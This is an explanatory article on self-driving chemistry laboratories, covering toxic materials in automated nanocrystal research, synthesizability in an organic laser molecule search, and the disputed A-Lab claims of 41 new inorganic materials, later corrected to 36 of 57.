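Dichloromethane and dimethylformamide mainly endanger workers, provided the manufacturer removes them from the finished product. Lead stays in the crystals, so it can also endanger anyone who breaks, burns or recycles the display.

Automation can reduce the danger to staff without making the product safer. Jha and colleagues' droplets stayed inside closed tubing, but people still handled lead outside the automated system when they made the starting crystals. They heated lead bromide in a flask to 180 °C, injected the caesium solution and purified the crystals in a centrifuge. Continuous production would require far more of these crystals.

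Guidance on safety in self-driving laboratories often concerns how the laboratory operates. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists "safe" among six traits future systems should have. It discusses control software with built-in safety protocols, and cameras that help robots work safely in changing surroundings. Canty and colleagues consider what kind of laboratory could best meet the rules on hazardous materials. Large shared facilities may find certification easier, although they need more of it. A small laboratory needs fewer certificates but may struggle to afford the required equipment.

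These measures protect people in the building, but a laboratory could follow all of them and still optimize a product that is unsafe to use. A safe product can also be hazardous to make, as when a harmless plastic requires a toxic starting material. Limits that protect staff therefore have to apply to the experiment (its reagents, amounts and temperatures), and limits that protect users have to apply to the product (what it contains and what leaks out of it).

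### Does basic research need to count toxicity?

Researchers could reply that a basic study should not have to meet all the regulations for a commercial product. Most recipes never leave the laboratory, and the amounts are tiny. Toxicity tests on 200 droplets containing the same lead would be expensive and provide little new information. The scientific findings also hold whether or not anyone sells the crystals. For example, Jha and colleagues found that reaction time mainly controls the exchange of bromide for chloride, while light intensity mainly controls the exchange for iodide.

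This is a good defence of the optical results, but it does not cover claims about manufacturing. Jha and colleagues write that practical use requires crystals that can be made at scale "with minimal environmental footprint", and they call their approach sustainable and industrially relevant. NC State quotes Abolhasani as saying that Rainbow makes scaling up "a seamless transition". Matching spectra at a larger scale show that the optical quality carries over, but not that a manufacturer could handle the solvents safely or sell a product with lead in it.

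The reply is also weaker if it assumes that researchers can perfect a recipe with lead and replace the lead later. The recipes may not carry over to a new material, even if the equipment and software do. The lead-based campaigns showed how to tune colour by exchanging halides, but the copper material's colour did not respond to any of the inputs that Sadeghi and colleagues varied.

A basic study could still report the lead content and the volume of each solvent per gram of product, including solvent used for rinsing. As with ingredient costs, the laboratory could calculate most of these figures from its records, and readers could use them to judge any claim about manufacturing.

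## Organic laser molecules: can the best candidate be made?

The campaigns described so far searched for recipes that the laboratory could carry out by mixing, heating or illuminating ingredients it already had. Searching for new molecules is harder because every candidate needs its own synthesis, and nobody may be able to make the candidate with the best predicted properties. Synthesizability is whether chemists can make a proposed molecule or material with a route and an amount of effort they find acceptable.

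In 2024 a group led by Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and Han Hao reported a search for molecules for organic solid-state lasers. Before the search began, they addressed synthesizability by limiting the candidates to molecules that one type of reaction could assemble from a stock of fragments.

A laser needs a gain medium, a material that amplifies the light passing through it. Organic lasers use a thin film of organic molecules, which could suit flexible devices and displays with very pure colours. When the project began, researchers had tested only 10 to 20 new materials in the previous few decades, according to *Published in the journal Science* (2024), an announcement by the Acceleration Consortium, the Toronto-based network behind the study.

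### Five laboratories sharing one search

Six teams worked in five laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. Chemistry World reports that one laboratory could prepare parts of a molecule and ship them to another for further synthesis and analysis.

A cloud platform collected the results, and the software updated its list of promising molecules after each one. The search was asynchronous, meaning that no laboratory had to wait for the others to finish. If one laboratory took two days per batch and another took six, waiting for both would leave the faster one idle for four days out of six. But an asynchronous search must account for unfinished experiments, or it may send nearly identical molecules to two laboratories. The group's published code, Strieth-Kalthoff and Hao's *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop (ACDC) Discovery of Organic Laser Materials*, includes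 a version of Bayesian optimization for choosing batches asynchronously from a fixed list.

The surrogate model needed a numerical description of each molecule. Hao (2024), in *Self-Driving towards the Best Organic Laser*, reports that established descriptions failed and that structure had no obvious correlation with performance. The group therefore trained a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as atoms linked by bonds, on quantum-chemical calculations. The network predicted six calculated properties with an average R² of 0.86, and the group then used what it had learned to model the experimental data. This R² measures agreement with the calculations, so it doesn't show how accurately the model predicted laser performance.

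### Gain cross section as a proxy

Chemistry World describes the aim as finding the material with the lowest lasing threshold, the minimum energy needed to make it lase. Measuring a threshold requires a film or a device. The robots instead tested dissolved molecules and obtained the gain cross section, a measure of how strongly an excited molecule amplifies passing light. Purification and spectroscopy took about 30 minutes per sample, and Hao calls the method a "fast and furious approximation of laser performance in solution".

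The usual formula for the gain cross section at wavelength λ is

σ(λ) = λ⁴Φg(λ) / (8πn²cτ)

Here Φ is the quantum yield, g(λ) the shape of the emission spectrum (scaled to an area of 1), n the refractive index of the solvent, c the speed of light and τ the average time an excited molecule takes to return to its ground state. A molecule scores well if it emits most of the energy it absorbs, quickly and in a narrow band. For example, a molecule that emits at 450 nanometres with a quantum yield of 90%, a lifetime of 1 nanosecond and a peak 50 nanometres wide has a cross section of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ square centimetres in a typical solvent, and doubling the lifetime would halve that cross section.

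A molecule can have a high gain cross section in solution and still make a poor laser. In a film, molecules sit close together and can lose energy to one another. Some excited molecules also absorb the light they should amplify, and others break down after repeated use. Of the three properties Hao lists for a state-of-the-art material, the gain cross section directly affects only the low threshold for amplified emission, not good stability or the ability to form films from solution.

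There is some evidence that the approach finds good materials. In an earlier study, *A Materials Acceleration Platform for Organic Laser Discovery*, Aguilar-Granda, Hotta and Yazdani used automated synthesis and optical tests and reported eight promising candidates. They measured the lasing thresholds of four in thin-film devices, and two matched the state of the art. This is encouraging, but results from four promising molecules don't show whether those the screen rejected would have lased well in a film. In the 2024 project, the Vancouver laboratory scaled up the synthesis of selected molecules, and the team in Japan made them into devices.

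During the two-month campaign, the laboratories made and tested more than 1,000 molecules and identified 21 top performers, or about 2%. Chemistry World reports that all 21 had better stimulated emission than the previous state of the art. Good candidates were rare among the first 500 molecules the group selected; Hao shows that most had a low gain cross section.

### Caps, bridges and cores

Every candidate consisted of five fragments in the order A–B–C–B–A, with a cap (A) at each end, a core (C) in the middle and a bridge (B) between the core and each cap. The two caps were identical, as were the two bridges, so the software chose only three fragments per candidate.

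The fragments joined through Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction in which a palladium catalyst links a carbon atom that carries a boron group to one that carries a halogen. The chemists repeated this reaction to build up each molecule. A typical synthesis of this kind has three steps:

1. Couple the boron group on a cap to the halogen on a bridge. The bridge also has a boron group of its own, but a chemical mask keeps it from reacting.
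2. Remove the mask.
3. Couple two copies of the cap–bridge piece to a core that carries two halogens.

The published catalogues contain 42 caps, 68 bridges and 162 cores. *La Agente Óptima*, which later searched the same fragments by computer, gives 42 × 68 × 162 = 462,672 possible combinations. The 272 fragments could therefore yield nearly half a million molecules, each with a plausible synthesis route. Other accounts of the 2024 search give smaller totals. Hao counts 190,624 candidates, and the Acceleration Consortium refers to more than 150,000 possible experiments.

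A plausible synthesis route can still fail in the lab. Hao notes that good conditions for the coupling were rare and that mining the literature for them did not work, so the researchers ran four rounds of automated reactions to find better general conditions. The effort was worthwhile because, under the building-block rule, improving one reaction helped with every molecule in the search space.

The rule also excluded many molecules that chemists could make. If the two ends of the molecule could differ, the same 272 fragments would give about 661 million combinations instead of 462,672. The search also left out molecules with fragments missing from the catalogues, branched molecules with three arms, and molecules made by fusing a bridge and a core into one rigid ring system after joining them. None of these exclusions depended on how well a molecule would lase, so the best organic laser molecule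 could easily be outside the search space. Milad Abolhasani, whose group built the nanocrystal laboratories but who was not involved in this study, praised it to Chemistry World but said that the field needs to automate a wider range of reactions, including ones with more difficult conditions.

### A soluble successor

The building-block rule did not ensure that the finished molecules would dissolve. A follow-up from the same research programme, *A self-driving lab for discovering tunable and soluble organic lasers* (2025), reports that such large molecules had caused solubility problems. An insoluble product is hard to purify, hard to test in solution, and impossible to make into a film by spreading a solution on a surface.

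The researchers changed the search space instead of adding solubility to the objective. The new candidates were smaller A–B–A molecules with a fluorene unit at each end. Fluorene easily carries long hydrocarbon chains, which help a molecule dissolve. According to *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, an account by one of the researchers, the new design needed only one coupling step, and many of the central fragments were commercially available.

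The new search space was much smaller, with 252 molecules. The researchers calculated their properties and picked 51 that seemed likely to emit at wavelengths above 500 nanometres, where few examples were known. The robots made and tested about 15 a day. Two of the molecules emitted in the near infrared, beyond 700 nanometres, and began to amplify light at low thresholds in films.

In this study, people chose the experiments by designing the candidates and organizing the batches, and the laboratory automated only the execution. This division of work was sensible because there were 252 candidates and a clear reason to prefer some of them. Bayesian optimization is more useful when there are too many candidates to run calculations on them all, or when the calculations predict the measurements poorly.

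### Checking a molecule after a program proposes it

Another approach is to let a program propose any molecule and then check whether chemists could make it. The quickest check is a score based on structure alone, such as the widely used synthetic accessibility score, which runs from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard). Fragments that are common in known compounds lower the score, and features such as unusual ring systems raise it. The score takes a fraction of a second to calculate, but it does not provide a synthesis route.

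A retrosynthesis planner tries to find one by working backwards:

1. Apply a known type of reaction in reverse, to split the molecule into simpler precursors.
2. Check whether each precursor is for sale.
3. Split the ones that are not, and repeat until every branch ends in something the laboratory can buy.

If a planner tries 50 ways to split each molecule, it may have to check 50⁴, or 6.25 million, sequences of four steps. It therefore follows only the branches that look most promising, and it can miss a route that exists.

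Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, used a synthesis planner to measure how often molecular generators propose molecules that chemists cannot readily make. These programs learn to write new molecular structures, often while maximizing a predicted property. On several tasks, they did well on popular benchmarks but proposed unrealistic structures. The benchmarks rewarded the predicted property, so an unrealistic structure could score as well as a realistic one.

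Gao and Coley also found that adding a term for synthetic complexity lowers performance on the primary objective. Some loss is to be expected, because the best molecule in a restricted set cannot score higher than the best in the full set. But if the higher-scoring molecule cannot be made, the laboratory could never have tested its predicted score, so excluding it does no practical harm.

*A generative model for molecule generation based on chemical reaction trees* (2021) used a synthesis planner called Retro* to look for routes to up to 1,000 molecules from each of four generators. The planner found no route for about half the molecules from JT-VAE, which assembles structures from chemical fragments without considering reactions.

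### Generators that propose a route as well

Some generators build each molecule through simulated reactions, so that every proposal comes with a route. In an early example, *A Model to Search for Synthesizable Molecules* (Bradshaw, Paige and colleagues, 2019), a generator chose a set of purchasable reactants and a second model predicted what they would form. Chemists could inspect the proposed synthesis along with the product.

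This generator, Molecule Chef, was also in the 2021 comparison. Each of its molecules came with a one-step route from purchasable reactants, but Retro* found routes for only 65.6% of them. The reaction model may have predicted products that would not form, or the planner may have lacked the right reaction or starting material. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not require anyone to make the molecules. The 2021 generator extended the approach from single reactions to trees of several and had the highest success rate of the four, according to its own developers.

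The question of whose rules to trust also arises with more recent generators. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) contrasts its own generator with constrained generators, which build molecules only from reaction templates (rules such as "an acid and an amine can form an amide"). The paper's generator can propose any structure, but it learns from the feedback of a retrosynthesis model called MEGAN to favour molecules that have synthesis routes.

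The 2025 paper notes that a planner may reject a molecule from a constrained generator simply because the two programs use different reaction rules, so it counts every molecule from such generators as synthesizable. This avoids penalizing generators for using different rules, but it makes the success rate of constrained generators 100% by definition. Learning from a planner has the advantage that the planner may suggest several routes to one molecule, but it takes more computing, so other researchers train models on synthesis routes in advance.

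Generators have therefore progressed from one-step routes to longer ones, and a chemist can now require a route from the start instead of filtering finished proposals. However, the success rates above measure agreement between computer programs. To show how many proposed routes work in a laboratory, chemists would have to try a random sample and report the failures.

The A–B–C–B–A rule is a simple, handmade version of a constrained generator. It allows only one type of coupling, so it can produce far fewer molecules than a generator with dozens of templates. But with only one reaction to work on, the chemists could spend months improving it and preparing the fragments for it.

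### An eight-step molecule against a two-step molecule

Suppose a program predicts laser performance on a scale where the best candidate, X, scores 100. Another candidate, Y, scores 92 but has a much shorter synthesis route.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted performance | 100 | 92 |
| Steps | 8 | 2 |
| Yield per step | 70% | 80% |
| Overall yield | 6% | 64% |
| Chance that the robot completes the route, at 85% per step | 27% | 72% |

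The way in which people include synthesizability determines which molecule the laboratory tries first:

- A search for performance alone picks X.
- A planner that answers only yes or no also leaves X in first place, because X has a route.
- A limit of five steps rules out X.
- A penalty for each step favours Y if it is more than 1.33 points, since X scores 8 points higher but needs six more steps.
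- A building-block search never considers X unless X happens to fit the pattern.

The choice also affects how much the software can learn. If the laboratory has time for 48 reaction steps, it can attempt six molecules like X and expect to finish one or two, or attempt 24 like Y and expect to finish about 17. Seventeen measurements would improve the surrogate model far more than one or two, and one of those 17 molecules might turn out better than X, whose score of 100 is only a prediction.

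This favours Y during the campaign, but X could still be the better product. A laser film needs very little material, so a manufacturer might accept an expensive synthesis for a lower threshold. Chemists can also shorten a route once they have a reason to work on it, but a search limited to two-step molecules would never give them one. One compromise is to let the robots search among molecules with short routes and have chemists attempt a few with long routes by hand if the model predicts a large enough gain.

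### What a single synthesizability score hides

Counting steps is a simplification. The three invented molecules below each need two steps, so a score based on step count would rank them equally.

| Molecule | Overall yield | Price of the main fragment | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12% | $20 per gram | none |
| Q | 60% | $900 per gram | none |
| R | 60% | $20 per gram | one step at −78 °C |

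P is a good choice for a test that needs 5 milligrams, since its low yield wastes less than a dollar's worth of material. The same yield would be a serious drawback at 100 grams. Q's fragment is affordable for one test, but its price may rule out production, as with the expensive ligands in the reaction campaigns. A chemist with a bath of dry ice and acetone can make R routinely, but a robot that cannot cool its vials cannot make it.

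How much effort chemists will accept also changes during a project. A chemist might spend three weeks on a difficult purification for one of the last two candidates for a device, but not for the 400th molecule in a first screen. Robots also change which syntheses are acceptable, because they are better suited than people to tedious work such as fifty identical couplings in sequence. A score learned from chemists' past choices may therefore be a poor guide for an automated laboratory.

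Researchers can avoid much of this loss by storing the route with each molecule and recording its steps, expected yield, fragment prices and equipment separately. Each laboratory could then set its own limits without discarding candidates that would suit another. In the example, a laboratory whose robot has no cooling would skip R, but a collaborator with a cold bath could still make it.

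## A-Lab: forty-one claimed new materials and the correction

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had to find out how to make inorganic compounds that the researchers knew only from calculations, whereas the organic laser search started from fragments that chemists knew how to join. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days.

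Other chemists soon objected that many of the compounds were already known, and that A-Lab had probably not made most of the rest. In January 2026 the team published a correction that changed the count to 36 of 57 and removed the word "novel" from the article's title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

### From a database entry to a powder

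The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, an open database of known and calculated crystal structures. They narrowed the list in five steps:

1. They kept entries marked "theoretical", which meant that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard collection of structures from experiments, had no match.
2. They kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The researchers allowed a shortfall of up to 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom.
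3. They dropped compounds with fewer than three elements, and those containing radioactive, very rare or toxic elements.
4. They dropped any composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a database of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates.
5. They dropped candidates likely to react with air, which left 146, and picked 58 whose starting powders were easy to get.

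Novelty was therefore a constraint on the search space, and the team checked it before the campaign by looking up compositions. The objective measured only how much of the target each sample contained. The team also excluded toxic elements, but its list included only mercury and arsenic, and seven of the targets contained lead.

To make an oxide or a phosphate, chemists usually mix powders of simpler compounds, called precursors, and heat the mixture until it reacts. A-Lab's first recipes came from software trained on 33,343 published procedures. The supplementary information to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes five such recipes for MgNi(PO₃)₄, a magnesium nickel phosphate. The first combined the most common precursor for each metal and for phosphorus. For the second, the software took the recipe for the most similar compound in its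 collection, a barium magnesium phosphate, and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. It adapted the other three from recipes for less similar compounds. Another model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and A-Lab used the average, 900 °C, for all five.

Robots carried out the remaining steps. One weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and transferred the mixture to crucibles. A second loaded the crucibles into furnaces, which held the samples at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the samples cooled, a third had them ground to a powder and placed the powder in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.

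### The 50% rule and ARROWS3

After each scan, software estimated the target's share of the product's weight. If the share was above 50%, A-Lab stopped working on that target. If no literature recipe exceeded 50%, A-Lab switched to an algorithm called ARROWS3 (Autonomous Reaction Route Optimization with Solid-State Synthesis) and continued until a recipe passed or it ran out of recipes.

ARROWS3 is a form of active learning, because each result affects the choice of the next experiment. It relies on two assumptions about chemistry, whereas standard Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate model of the yield and scores candidates with an acquisition function such as expected improvement. The first assumption is that solids usually react two at a time, where their grains touch. The second is that a recipe tends to stall if the early reactions release most of the available energy and leave little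 to form the target. Chemists call the energy that remains for a step its driving force.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Repeat a failed recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower, to see which intermediate compounds form first.
2. Work out which pairs of solids reacted, and add them to a database that serves all the targets.
3. Choose new precursors that avoid the unhelpful reactions, giving priority to those with the largest driving force to form the target.
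4. Test them at the low temperature, then raise it by 100 °C at a time until the product is more than 50% target or the temperature is back at its original value.
5. Skip the higher temperatures for any precursors that form the same intermediates as a set that has already failed.

The last step can save many experiments. For CaTiNiP₂O₉, the available precursors gave 18 combinations, which would have required 72 experiments at four temperatures. Earlier results had shown that one of the precursors, calcium hydroxide, turns into calcium oxide on heating, which cut the number to 48. A-Lab then found that every combination led to one of two sets of intermediates, neither of which reacted further, so it stopped working on the target without running most of the 48.

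The search for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, went better. Four literature recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, all four produced the same two intermediates, calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which left a driving force of only 8 meV per atom to form the target. ARROWS3 proposed two precursor sets containing pairs of solids that A-Lab had not yet tried. One followed the same route, but the other formed a different intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which left 77 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C, this recipe gave a product that was 75% target. That satisfied the 50% rule, so A-Lab stopped without looking for a purer product.

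In the original account, A-Lab ran 355 experiments, and 37% of the recipes produced their targets. Literature recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds. ARROWS3 improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had not formed with the literature recipes. Of the 17 failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers reground and reheated some of these samples by hand, or repeated the recipe at a higher temperature, and obtained two more targets, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂.

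### How X-rays identify a powder

The campaign's decisions and its final count both depended on identifying each powder correctly, and A-Lab did this with X-ray diffraction. A crystal contains regularly spaced layers of atoms. X-rays reflect from each layer, and the reflections reinforce one another only at certain angles, given by

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d the distance between repeating layers and θ the angle between the beam and the layers. Instruments report 2θ. Most laboratories use copper X-rays, which have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (0.154 nanometres). At that wavelength, a spacing of 4.2 ångströms gives a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. A powder has grains in every orientation, so one scan collects peaks from all the sets of layers. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where in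 that unit.

A mixture's pattern is the sum of its components' patterns. Chemists separate them with Rietveld refinement. They list the compounds that might be present, calculate the pattern the mixture should give, and adjust the amounts, the dimensions of the repeating units and the widths of the peaks until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The result includes each compound's share of the mixture's weight.

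These shares cover only the compounds on the list. Suppose a sample is 40% target, 30% a by-product on the list and 30% a by-product that isn't. The software divides the whole weight between the two listed compounds and reports 40/70, or 57%, target, so the sample passes the 50% rule when it should have failed.

A-Lab automated both stages. A neural network picked the likely compounds, and a second program did the refinement. That program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for reducing the mismatch between the patterns and a penalty for taking too many steps. The team trained it on eight patterns from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. They then applied it to targets that together contained 33 elements.

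The team also had no measured patterns for the targets, so it simulated patterns from the calculated structures. Calculated crystal volumes tend to be about 4% too large. Another model reduced the average volume error to 1.8%, or about 0.6% in length. The software therefore had to allow for small differences between the predicted and measured peak positions.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Most of the dispute is about compositional disorder in crystals. Many crystals have positions that either of two similar elements can occupy. The crystal is ordered if each element occupies its own positions, and disordered if the two are mixed at random. If chemists can vary the proportions continuously, as with sodium and potassium in a mixture of their chlorides, they call the material a solid solution.

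Diffraction can distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. Mg₃NiO₄, for example, has the same structure as table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating in a cubic grid, and nickel occupies a quarter of the metal positions. In the ordered version that the Materials Project predicts, layers with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium alternate with layers that contain only magnesium. This pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms, which produces a peak at 21.1°. In the disordered version, every layer is on average a quarter nickel. The layers are then all alike and 2.1 ångströms apart, so the reflections that would produce the peak at 21.1° cancel out.

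The method fails when the two elements scatter X-rays almost equally. Scattering depends mainly on the number of electrons. Tin and antimony ions with their usual charges in oxides have 46 electrons each, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the pattern.

### The critics' test for a new material

The most detailed critique came from a group led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton University and Robert Palgrave at University College London. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the requirement that a new material must differ from every known one, and that anyone who claims one must explain how it differs. Chemists in different fields might disagree about whether a solid solution with 20% potassium is a different material from one with 10%. But if the only difference from a known material is that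 the atoms are ordered, the discoverers have to show that ordering.

Leeman and colleagues also object to looking only for evidence that the target is present, because different structures can give the same pattern. They say chemists should try to explain the measured pattern with known compounds, including leftover starting materials, and claim a new compound only if it explains the data better. Chemists should also measure which elements the sample contains, which usually requires a nearly pure sample. The critics mostly judged A-Lab's materials by the team's own criterion for novelty, absence from the ICSD, although they pointed out that many known compounds are missing from that database.

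The critics examined 43 samples, the 41 that A-Lab had claimed plus the two that the researchers had finished by hand. By their account, the team's own results classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than 50% of the sample. Both hand-finished samples were among the 36, so seven of the 41 claimed compounds had not met the 50% rule. That rule determined when A-Lab stopped, but the team counted any target it had detected.

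### Four kinds of error

Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as successes, and many had more than one.

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very badly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| There is no evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
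| The compound is correct but already known | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

The published fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, a barium oxide with zirconium and tin, left several clear peaks unexplained. The critics accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances: two starting materials (tin oxide and zirconium oxide), barium tin oxide (44% of the weight), and a disordered material with the same composition as the target (21%). If the critics' fit is right, the sample fails the 50% rule even when the disordered material is counted as the target.

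A-Lab's target for Mg₃NiO₄ was an ordered crystal. The measured pattern lacks the peak at 21.1° that the ordered crystal would produce, and the structure file the team supplied with its fit describes a disordered crystal. In solid solutions of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for decades, the repeating unit shrinks almost in proportion to the amount of nickel, from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The sample therefore had the intended composition but not the predicted arrangement of atoms. The original paper disclosed that when an ordered structure fitted badly and the team suspected disorder, the team tried a disordered version and counted a match as a success.

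A-Lab's data don't show that its Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ is ordered. Tin and antimony share one set of positions in this compound. The predicted structure has them in order, but the ICSD contains a disordered version, which Cascales, Alonso and Rasines reported in 1986. The two versions have almost identical diffraction patterns because the tin and antimony ions have the same number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues fitted A-Lab's data with the known material and some leftover tin oxide. Peak positions don't distinguish the two versions either. A-Lab reported five lead antimony oxides of this type, and the dimensions of their repeating units are within 0.5% of those of the known disordered versions, which is less than the average error in the predictions.

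**Known compounds.** Barth and colleagues described MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ in 1993. A small peak near 17° in A-Lab's pattern does indicate some order among the magnesium atoms and the empty positions between them, but the 1993 paper had already reported and discussed that peak.

The sample without any of the four errors was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that ARROWS3 had reached by changing precursors. The critics called its synthesis convincing. They were willing to accept two others, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, mainly because other researchers had already made them. This gives a success rate of 3 in 58, or 5%. All three had been reported by the time the A-Lab paper came out, so the critics concluded that A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

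Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs. They also did not know the instrument's settings, and they say that their fits could be improved. For most of the 18 phosphates, they made only preliminary matches to known compounds. Their evidence strongly supports the conclusion that the 2023 paper had not proved its claims, but it is weaker support for their statement that A-Lab had not made most of the targets. For example, X-rays can hardly distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, so the pattern neither shows order nor rules it out. The critics prefer the known material in such cases because it is the simpler explanation.

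### Why the targets included so many known materials

Disorder affected the choice of targets before synthesis began. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the usual calculations need a whole atom at each position and cannot handle a position that is half magnesium and half nickel. If chemists know a material only in its disordered form, the ICSD has no entry for an ordered version. The Materials Project can then list the ordered version as theoretical, so that version passes the first step of the screening.

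Looking up compositions in the fourth step can also miss such materials. Papers on solid solutions often give one formula for a whole series. For example, Feng and Seehra reported magnesium nickel oxides in 1992 as NiₚMg₁₋ₚO, where p is the share of nickel. At p = 0.25, this is Mg₃NiO₄ with all the numbers divided by four, but a search for the text "Mg₃NiO₄" would not match that formula.

The calculations also favour order because they apply to absolute zero. Stability depends on free energy, which random mixing lowers at high temperatures. When two elements mix in equal parts, the reduction is at most kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or 76 meV at 1,000 °C. In MgTi₂NiO₆, another target, magnesium and nickel share two of every ten atomic positions, so mixing could lower the free energy by about 15 meV per atom. The ordered version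 could be 10 meV per atom more stable at absolute zero and still be less stable than the disordered one at 1,000 °C.

Researchers have been developing methods to calculate the energies of disordered materials since the 1950s, but these methods take more computing or are less accurate. Leaving disorder out makes it practical to screen many thousands of compounds, but somebody then has to check each promising prediction for a known disordered relative. This check also matters for larger databases of predicted crystals.

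Szymanski and colleagues argue that disordered products should count as successes because screening projects commonly use ordered models. This is reasonable if the purpose is to test whether a composition forms a single compound with roughly the predicted structure. Leeman and colleagues reject this argument as a basis for claiming a discovery. Order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so researchers who wanted the ordered crystal for its predicted properties might find the disordered one useless.

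### The team's replies and the correction

Leeman and colleagues report that Gerbrand Ceder's group, which led the work, accepted in its first replies that A-Lab did not match the standards of human chemists. The group maintained that the system "offers a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made", after which people could improve the synthesis and study the material. On novelty, the group answered that the compounds were new to A-Lab. Dairaghi calls this "a semantic retort" in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, an article in *Helix*, a science magazine run by editors at Northwestern University's journalism school.

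The formal correction keeps that definition. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that readers had misinterpreted the claims of novelty, which were meant to indicate that the materials were new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original text. In 2023 the team wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, and that it had verified each candidate's novelty against experimental sources. Those statements were about the scientific literature, although the team warned that its checks were not exhaustive. The corrected article drops the figure of 52 and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

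The team also refined all the diffraction patterns again by hand, and reviewers assessed the results. This time they checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks, which is close to what the critics had asked for. They concluded that 36 of the 40 reported successes were correct. For the other four, known compounds have patterns too similar to the target's to be distinguished by X-ray diffraction alone. The team removed one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the platform.

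| | 2023 paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Counted as made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The 36 compounds in the correction are a different set from the 36 in the critics' table of errors. The critics' 36 were the samples the team originally classed as more than half target, including the two finished by hand and Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈. The correction leaves out all three. Its 36 are the original 41 minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the four inconclusive compounds, and they include targets that made up less than half of their samples.

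On PubMed Central, the one-sentence summary of the corrected article still gives the old figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab team's newer system for analysing diffraction patterns passes ambiguous results to a human expert.

### Was the target present, was it pure, and was it new?

The dispute is easier to follow as three separate questions, because a sample can pass on one and fail on another. A wrong answer to either of the first two would mean that someone or something had misread a measurement. The third question is whether the material was new, and a correct measurement could not settle it because the objective omitted novelty.

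The A-Lab team now says the target was present for 36 compounds, counting disordered versions, and accepts that X-rays cannot settle four more. The critics, writing before the correction, accepted three. Part of this gap comes from how the target is defined. Both sides could agree from the X-ray pattern that the Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ sample was mostly the disordered oxide, and the team would still record a success while the critics recorded a failure.

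In other cases, the disagreement is about which compounds formed. The target K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ contains titanium and chromium in one crystal. The critics matched the product's diffraction pattern with a known phosphate that contains only titanium, plus separate chromium oxide. If they are right, the chromium never entered the phosphate, and the target did not form in either version. Measuring the elements in individual grains could settle this by showing whether the chromium is in the phosphate or in a separate oxide. The supplementary information describes such a measurement for only one target, CaCr₂P₂O₉, which A-Lab failed to make.

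The two sides largely agree about the samples' purity. Szymanski and colleagues now state that many samples contain prominent by-products, probably from incomplete reactions, and that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively. They suggest heating the samples for longer and regrinding them between heatings. They still consider the software generally reliable at finding the main component, which is what A-Lab needs to choose its next recipe.

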